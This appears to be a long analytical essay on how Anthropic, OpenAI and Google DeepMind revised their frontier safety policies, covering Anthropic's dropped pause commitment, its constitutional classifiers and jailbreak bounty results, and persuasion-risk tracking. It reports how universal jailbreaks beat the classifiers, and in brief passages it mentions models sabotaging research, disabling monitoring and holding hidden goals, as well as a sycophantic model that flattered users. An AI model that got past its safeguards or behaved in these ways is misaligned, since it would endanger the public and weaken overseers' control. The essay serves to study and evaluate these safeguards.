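A lab that is unsure whether its model is dangerous can more easily justify a safeguard that sacrifices little. In a hypothetical example, a lab thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has passed a threshold, and that if it has, releasing it with the old safeguards would do 10 units of harm. The expected harm is 3 units. Filters that prevent the harm at a loss of 1 unit are worth having, but a pause at a loss of 8 units is not. The same doubt would therefore lead the lab to accept ASL-3 but resist a pause. However, the lab bears the loss from a pause while the public suffers most of the harm from a release, so the lab has a reason to underestimate both the probability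 and the size of the harm. A commitment made in advance was supposed to counter that incentive.

Anthropic also narrowed the security half of ASL-3 in the same month it activated the standard. Version 2.2 no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that weapons makers were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak that works for many users than by stealing the weights. This is plausible, and Karnofsky considered protection against skilled employees with authorized access unrealistic in the time available. But when a lab changes a standard just as it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the lab fixed a mistake or relaxed the standard because it was hard to meet.

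### Nine versions in three years

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Requires an argument that a model is far from each threshold, in place of fixed tests; allows six months between full assessments instead of three; adds a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold; splits the AI research threshold in two; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
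| 2.2 | May 2025 | Removes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Removes the unilateral pause commitment; adds public goals and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold; notes that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives an oversight trust power over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
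| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Rewrites the AI research threshold again; lets Anthropic restrict full Risk Reports to about 200 staff |

When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026, version 3.4 was still the latest.

Several of the early changes relaxed requirements that Anthropic had found hard to meet. In 2024, for example, it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy doubled the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse and said that rushing made the tests worse, which may well be true. Not every change relaxed the policy. Version 2.0 added a threshold, and version 3.2 gave an outside body more power.

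The pause commitment changed most in 2026. When Anthropic introduced version 2.0, it stressed that it would still not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 commits it to delay in only two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building what it calls a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has that lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

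The usual case is probably that several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Neither commitment applies in that case, although that is when a pause might be most needed.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added a reassurance that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, and version 3.4 (2026) keeps it. This adds no obligation, because any company can consider pausing. Anthropic itself called the addition a clarification.

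The AI research threshold shows how hard it is to write a trigger for a pause. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic later specified that it meant the rate of progress. In its example, compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double that rate, effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, because two years of growth would happen in one.

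Version 3.4 requires the rate of progress to be double both what Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI researchers keep it at ninefold. Ninefold is two threefold increases in a year, so AI has doubled the rate, but this doesn't count under version 3.4 because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this case the trend might just continue. The distinction is sensible, but it means AI could be doing a great deal of a lab's research without triggering anything. The policy has a separate trigger for models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

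### The reasons for version 3

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, governments had been slow to act, and the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had passed it and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Such ambiguity is a better reason to clarify a threshold than to drop the pause, because the old rule already covered what to do when in doubt. Anthropic's main complaint was that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other labs and governments to act.

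Anthropic had some success to report with governments, since California, New York and the EU had all begun to require safety frameworks. But Karnofsky argued that no law came close to demanding specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. One critic objected that developers are already asked under the EU's Code of Practice to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Because developers make that judgement themselves, the code is a weak substitute for a regulator who can stop a rival.

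Anthropic's most quotable evidence of how hard the higher levels would be comes from the research institute RAND, which says that its top security level, SL5, is "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. But the new policy recommends a lower standard for the industry, close to SL4, even when AI can automate AI research. SL4 is still very demanding, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves in time without a pause or something like it.

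Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would betray the spirit of the policy. Instead, it openly dropped the commitment. It argued mainly that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen."

### What the old policy rewarded

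Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. The strongest argument for it is his account of how the old policy worked inside the company. He thinks ASL-3 went fairly well because the goal was hard but reachable, and he doubts that departments with different priorities would otherwise have cooperated on blocking jailbreaks.

He saw the urgency disappear with ASL-4, whose goals were abstract and intimidating. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste effort, or improve security bit by bit and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

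The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to find its models safe. If it concluded that a model had passed a high threshold, it would have to pause, perhaps for years. Karnofsky expected that the people writing risk assessments would constantly have to argue either that the model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough. He thought this was bad for the company's judgement of risk.

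A rule can also direct effort to the wrong place. Anthropic's security work for ASL-3 focused on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network, which make it harder to steal large files such as model weights. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable bet, but worried that the company had neglected many small, dull improvements that would protect it against more kinds of attack.

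He now wants goals that are ambitious but achievable, whereas the old ones came from asking what would keep the risk low. The new goals could easily become an aspiration level that follows performance. If achievable goals aren't enough to make a model safe, the company can meet all of them and still build a dangerous one.

Karnofsky's diagnosis is persuasive, partly because nobody could have observed these effects in 2023, but his remedy is more debatable. If people assess risk too leniently because an honest answer would stop the company, one solution is to remove the penalty for an honest answer, which is mostly what Version 3 does. Another is to have outsiders who don't face that penalty assess the risk, and to give their conclusions some force. Karnofsky also has an interest in the outcome, as an employee and as the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, although he took responsibility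 for the change and defended it in detail.

### What replaced the pause

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At the AI research threshold, for example, it recommends that a developer show that even its own chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans at that threshold include better security research, complete logs of its AI development and tests of its models' alignment, but it says it can't guarantee that these will be enough.

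The plans appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. It met an easy goal, launching ambitious security projects within six weeks, and replaced it with more detailed ones. In February 2026 it set a harder goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September.

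Anthropic set a baseline and a deadline for that goal before the result was known, which it never did for ASL-4. But it also chose the goal, said at the outset that it was moderately confident of success, and assessed the result itself. If Anthropic misses a goal, the Roadmap requires it to report the failure but not to delay a model. Anthropic also promises to try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them.

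Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and assessing whether the benefits justify them. The August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the case against dangerous misalignment into eight claims and lists ways the case could be wrong. It rates the company only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has a pervasive flaw that nobody has noticed, though it considers such a flaw very unlikely. This candour somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that staff can be more honest when a bad answer doesn't force the company to stop.

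The policy requires outside experts to review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version and publish their comments, but can't stop a release. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. Karnofsky said the policy didn't require review sooner because this kind of review was untested and Anthropic was already trying it voluntarily.

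GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, welcomed the Roadmap and the Risk Reports in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but noted that both still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep in practice. It also feared that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

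### Did the promise ever bind anyone?

The harshest critics think the commitment was never real. If the company can rewrite a promise to pause whenever it no longer wants to pause, then whether it pauses depends on whether its leaders think pausing is a good idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI labs, reacted to version 3 by reminding people that he had called the policy empty. In the discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader asked where he had said so earlier.

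Others had believed the promise and felt misled. One critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, often when he complained that Anthropic was speeding up AI development. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a question of trust and asked how much Anthropic had benefited from people who relied on its commitments.

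Karnofsky replied that a new kind of policy was bound to change a lot, and that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In his view, such policies were a way to focus a company's safety work, build agreement about the risks and prepare for regulation, and a voluntary pause by one company was never a main goal. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression, but said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

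Early writing on responsible scaling policies partly supports him. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* defended the approach but argued that voluntary policies could not replace regulation. It also listed a higher probability of a pause as one of their benefits, so people who expected Anthropic to pause had some basis for it.

People can reasonably rely on a promise even when whoever made it has the power to break it, so Anthropic's right to revise the policy doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic could have written from the start that it would pause only if its competitors did too. Instead, its summary gave an unconditional commitment, and the exceptions were much less prominent. Arguably, Anthropic broke no rule of its own policy but did go back on something it had encouraged people to believe.

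### A crossed threshold and a voluntary delay

In an amendment to its stock market prospectus dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reached the AI research threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its rate of progress and "what we expect from future models," not on any current model. A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

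Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The difference could still matter for outside review, because the policy requires a review when a *model* crosses the threshold. It is unclear whether a forecast about the company's progress is enough to require one.

The announcement came less than nine months after Anthropic had removed the pause commitment. Karnofsky had written in February that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. The old policy might not have forced a pause in November, because its thresholds were worded differently from the new ones and applied to particular models. But the announcement would have had far more serious consequences for Anthropic under the old policy, and the company might have been slower to make it.

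On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

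Amodei had been moving toward this for some months. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs must slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. Even so, he called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is another promise to stop, but it sets no threshold or test.

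### Learning, a lower standard, or rivals?

Learning from experience would explain most of the new design. Anthropic kept the pressure that had worked for ASL-3, replaced vague future requirements with specific goals, and separated the assessment of risk from the penalty for finding it. It has kept correcting its thresholds, and some of the later changes gave outsiders more power. The delay in November also fits this explanation, because it shows that the company can slow down without a rule forcing it to.

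Learning is less convincing as an explanation for removing the pause itself. Anthropic never tried the commitment at a level where pausing would have hurt the company, so it had no evidence of what a pause would achieve. Karnofsky objected to pausing because he predicted that rivals would treat it as an opportunity and governments would see it as a false alarm. He may be right, but Anthropic couldn't have learned that from two years of running the policy.

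The timing would make sense if Anthropic lowered its standards as the time to meet them approached. It dropped its promise to define the next level's tests shortly before ASL-3 began, narrowed ASL-3 security in the month it took effect, and removed the pause two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out an AI research threshold. Barkett and colleagues test for slipping standards by checking whether wording becomes more permissive over time, and Anthropic's wording on stopping did. Anthropic says it wanted to change the policy before the higher levels applied, to avoid doing so under pressure. That is more honest than waiting for the deadline, but outsiders can't tell from the dates which explanation is right.

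Competition best explains why Anthropic removed the commitment instead of keeping a pause with a clearer trigger. The concern was what would happen if Anthropic stopped and nobody else did. The company itself gives competition as a reason, and both remaining commitments to delay depend on what competitors do. No particular rival's launch seems to have determined the timing, since Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for a year.

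On this evidence, Anthropic gave up the pause commitment mainly because it was unwilling to stop alone, and it did so in early 2026 because stopping had become a real possibility. What it had learned determined much of the replacement policy. The November delay is some evidence against this conclusion, but not enough to overturn it. No rule required the delay, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company that sets the length of its own pause can keep it short enough to stay competitive, whereas a pause under the old commitment would have lasted until the safeguards were ready. It would count in Anthropic's favour if it published its conditions for resuming training, and then kept waiting for them to be met after a rival had released a stronger model.

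## Input and output classifiers, built to meet a lab's own rule

Under the policy that contained its pause commitment, Anthropic could release a model that might help people make weapons only if the model's safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. To meet this standard, Anthropic built constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen what users send to Claude and what Claude sends back. Anthropic has published test results for several versions, including one that members of the public bypassed.

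### How written rules become a filter

The process starts with a constitution, which here means a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone buy restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes many requests and answers of each kind. Software translates and rewords them, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The lab knows which rule produced each example, so nobody has to label them by hand.

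The lab fine-tunes two language models on this data: an input classifier that reads the user's request, and an output classifier that reads the answer as Claude writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless answers. To cover a new danger, the lab edits the rules and repeats the process.

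In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed for a method that would resist universal jailbreaks, be practical to run, and adapt quickly to new threats. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. The team concentrated on these because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting detailed help with each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed help with all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are no longer independent, because a strategy that works for one step probably works for the next.

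### The first tests

The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. None got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result was weak evidence of how well any system Anthropic could sell would resist attack.

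The team also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of the participants' prompts. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse harmful requests, so the training that labs had relied on for years did little by itself against determined attackers. The input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%.

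A second version used smaller classifiers and more rules about what to allow. On computer-generated attacks seeking chemical weapons information, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38% that could be due to chance, and added 23.7% to computing costs. It blocked more attacks than Claude with its ordinary safety training, and more than any of three filters made by giving Claude instructions without fine-tuning. It also refused less and cost less than those filters. The 0.38% figure applies only to rules covering chemical weapons. With rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the team estimated false alarms at about 1.74% of traffic.

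In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a version of its classifiers that guarded against chemical weapons questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got past at least the first of eight questions and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

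The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find that out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. The most useful result may be the time the four successful participants needed, which averaged 50 hours and was at least 33, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

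### Deciding what counted as robust

Anthropic's researchers had until the next major model release to solve the problem its rule had set. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections whether or not tests showed they were needed. The company wanted to be ready early and to start finding flaws. That model, Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025 with classifiers that initially covered only biological weapons.

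The rule required tests by attackers but did not set a number of hours or a passing score. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to set a precise target, and adopted a "largely qualitative interpretation" of its own standard. Under this interpretation, it had to identify the most likely ways that AI could help someone build such a weapon, and put significant obstacles in the way of anyone attempting them.

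Anthropic published this interpretation three months after the public challenge. On a reading that allowed no universal jailbreaks, the system in the challenge would already have failed. The company argued that the policy also required it to fix jailbreaks quickly, which would make little sense if the policy allowed none. That is a good argument, but the classifiers still passed a test whose standard Anthropic settled after seeing most of the results.

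The evidence for the released version was also indirect, because its classifiers were smaller than those in the large public tests and were meant to raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic partly made up for this by testing the version it planned to release on attacks that had extracted detailed answers in earlier trials. That version stopped 98.3% of these attacks, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack.

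Anthropic made one numerical prediction, that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or at most 37 to 73 days a year. It has a bounty program and hires companies to watch for such jailbreaks, so it could publish the actual number of days.

### Cutting the cost

Further testing showed that the two classifiers shared a weakness, since neither evaluated an answer together with the request that prompted it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described three successive replacements. The first uses one classifier that checks the whole exchange. The second adds a classifier that uses less compute to check every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The third uses a linear probe for the first check, reusing Claude's own activations.

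| System | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

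A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The classifiers clearly need less computing than before. The probe passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computing.

It is less certain that the final system is the hardest to break, because the comparison depends on a single vulnerability. At the original system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence is stronger that the three newer systems, taken together, are harder to break than the original. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the original rate. These comparisons treat the attempts as independent, which they weren't, and the questions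 and rewards also changed between tests.

The new system's refusal rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for an updated version of the original design. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The new system refused slightly more than the two systems that came just before it.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours. The paid participants did not find one for the previous system either, but experts outside the bounty program did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Whether a bounty program finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on who takes part.

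### What happened in released models

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that caught almost every question about biology and sent it to a less capable model. The company acknowledged at launch that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months while the company refined them.

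This is close to satisficing, except that Anthropic then looked for a better filter. Over the next several weeks, it rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. Fable 5 still could not help with professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

Anthropic gave no comparable figure for harmful requests that the new filter misses. It said only that it had verified the filter would "generally trigger" on harmful and ambiguous content. It may not want to tell attackers more. But a lab that tunes a filter after release will hear mostly about false alarms, because customers notice them and complain, while missed requests may never come to light.

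People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the safeguards soon after launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with partner organizations and reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A scale like this would be more convincing if outsiders did the scoring.

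### Similar filters at OpenAI and Google

In July 2025, OpenAI added a two-stage biology filter to ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and uses software for its user. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then determines whether each answer is safe to show. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework required these safeguards because, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, it was treating the system as "High" capability in biology. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had activated the safeguards anyway.

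On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about a third of its flags were false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on early versions, and OpenAI patched them all. OpenAI also gave a quiz about biological weapons to people using the guarded system and to people with only search engines and other ordinary resources, and found no large benefit from the system. Nobody in the study used an unguarded version, so the result can't show whether the filter made the difference.

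Google's clearest example is the set of probes it was using by January 2026 to check Gemini's prompts for cyberattack requests. Kramár and colleagues argued that better protection is needed as models become more capable, that training a model to refuse is not robust enough, and that checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost. They cited both of Anthropic's classifier papers.

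Anthropic counts the spread of biological weapons classifiers as a success of its policy. Imitation probably played some part, at least in the technical design, but three labs with similar policies and similar test results could have arrived at filters without copying one another. OpenAI said its safeguards built on more than a year of work on biological and chemical risk, and testers had tried an earlier version on its model o3. Anthropic could not rule out dangerous biological ability in May 2025, and OpenAI took the same precaution in July. In August, The Decoder reported, Google acknowledged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached an early-warning threshold for such weapons.

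### Why this goal led to a tested technique

With its classifiers, Anthropic could write down what it wanted to prevent, pay people to try to cause it, and measure the drawbacks of preventing it. It had none of these advantages with ASL-4, whose requirements it never fully defined. OpenAI had only some of them with weak-to-strong generalization, which was meant for models that did not yet exist.

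Feedback was also unusually fast. Anthropic reported that it could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two. In one experiment, it trained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. The team also learned quickly that this improvement had raised false alarms on one set of biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

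A classifier is separate from the model it protects, so a team can easily discard a failed design. It can build a new classifier, find that it performs worse, and try another while the old one stays in service. This makes a competency trap less likely, because nobody has to release a worse product to practice a new method. Anthropic replaced its original design within a year of first using it in a released model, even though it believed the design met its standard.

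Anthropic kept looking after a technique had passed, although satisficing would predict that the search ends at that point. New vulnerabilities and the 23.7% computing overhead both gave the company reason to continue. Labs pay for computing whether or not anyone attacks, so an expensive safeguard keeps attracting attention, while an inexpensive but weak one may not. In the published figures, computing overhead fell by a factor of about 29 between the first design and the last, while the rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by a factor of less than four.

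### The problems that are hard to score

Labs may put their effort into the dangers they can measure and neglect the rest. Anthropic's policy named weapons in 2023, before the classifiers existed, so it did not pick this danger because it had a filter ready. The concern is stronger within the problem of misuse, where the tests concentrate on attackers who need detailed answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against someone who needs only a little help. It considers that case less likely, but counting universal jailbreaks would also reveal little about it.

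These classifiers also don't change a model's aims. A model could sabotage its developer's research without ever mentioning a weapon. Lab policies also give misalignment less attention. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four kinds of risk covered by the company's framework, including weapons and cyberattacks, and adds only "an exploratory approach" for misalignment. All three labs do research on misalignment, so this doesn't prove that they neglect it. It may be harder to write a rule for a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for.

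Sharma and colleagues suggest that new rules could extend their method to misaligned behaviour by the model itself. A filter might well catch some of it, such as an attempt to disable monitoring, but testing the filter would be difficult. A lab can pay people to attack a weapons filter, then fix the weaknesses they find. To test a filter against a model with hidden goals, the lab would first have to build such a model, as Anthropic did in its 2025 exercise, and it would not know how closely that model resembled one that acquired its goals by accident.

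## Persuasion risk: one lab stops tracking it, another starts

Persuasion is harder to test for than weapons advice because the harm depends on what a person ends up believing. OpenAI began tracking it in 2023 under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, and stopped in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. The two labs made opposite decisions although they had access to the same published research.

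### How OpenAI rated persuasive models

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI rated models in each category from low to critical. A model rated medium on persuasion could write roughly as convincingly as a typical human writer, and one rated critical could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. Under the framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place.

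In 2024, OpenAI measured how far GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated its persuasion risk just inside medium. OpenAI tested later models on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Human raters compared the models' replies with people's. By January 2025, o1 and o3-mini were more persuasive than roughly 80 to 90% of the human replies. OpenAI still rated them medium because it saw no clearly superhuman performance, which it defined as above the 95th percentile.

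That test is a rough measure of the danger, because a rater who finds an argument persuasive hasn't necessarily changed their mind, let alone their vote. But the scores had risen far enough that a high rating, which would have blocked a release, looked plausible.

### What OpenAI removed, and where it put the issue

The April 2025 revision kept three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also reduced the scale to two levels, "High", which requires adequate safeguards before release, and "Critical", which requires them during development too. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" because it had not used them in running the policy. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had reached only medium on persuasion. Removing that category therefore mainly gave up a future commitment.

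To be tracked under the new rules, a risk has to meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the capability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the harm in the same way, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021.
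- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion," but didn't say which criteria they fail. The most likely are severity and speed. A campaign of AI-written propaganda could decide an election without killing anyone, and it would probably take weeks, giving others time to respond. Persuasion also fits the "net new" test poorly, since propaganda long predates language models, though it has become cheaper to produce.

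The criteria can't fully explain the decision, because OpenAI created a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to that list but put persuasion on neither list.

OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level." In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. It also said it would keep studying how models affect users emotionally, and it supported technical standards and state laws on labelling where content comes from. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory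 matter instead of a core risk.

Some of these measures may do more good than a rating did. A company can ban an influence operation's accounts without knowing how persuasive its model is. But if it no longer measures persuasiveness before release, it may not learn of a sudden improvement until people are already exploiting it.

Nine days after the revision, OpenAI began rolling out the version of GPT-4o that flattered users and was too quick to agree with them. Testing under the old category would probably not have caught this, because the ChangeMyView test measured how well a model argues against people's opinions.

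### What Google DeepMind added

Google DeepMind's framework, first published in May 2024, centers on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. The lab runs early-warning tests and sets alert thresholds below each level so it has time to respond. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale.

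Google DeepMind justified the new level mostly by citing its own research. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the level put into practice the lab's earlier work on how AI systems manipulate people. The lab called the level exploratory and warned that it might change substantially. The definition contains no number, so outsiders can't tell how large a change in belief counts as "substantial."

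Google DeepMind agreed with part of the case for treating persuasion as less urgent. It recommended only moderate security for a manipulative model's weights because harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Under OpenAI's criteria, the lab no longer tracks a risk if its harm would be slow and repairable. The two labs may therefore have understood the danger in much the same way and differed mainly in how their policies treat slow harms.

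The two labs also defined the category differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases. Giving someone good evidence is persuasion but not manipulation. OpenAI's 2023 category covered both, so a model could have received a worse rating for making better arguments.

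Neither lab has reversed its choice since. In April 2026, Google DeepMind kept the definition and the "exploratory" label. It slightly raised the recommended security, as it did for its levels on weapons and cyberattacks. It also introduced lower "tracked capability levels" for less extreme dangers, but set none for manipulation.

OpenAI returned to persuasion risk in a different document, its Frontier Governance Framework. This legal compliance document from May 2026 lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI sets three risk tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, which it prefers to handle by monitoring after release. This seems to conflict with the EU's Code of Practice, which, in the passage METR quotes, calls for companies to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify.

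When OpenAI published the new document, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting that framework too, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The reported reasons were the Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability, so persuasion does not seem to have prompted the rewrite.

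### The evidence, and when it arrived

Both labs could have read *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in September 2024. They had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was strong evidence that a model can change firmly held views, but because the model had persuaded people of something true, it was weak evidence of danger.

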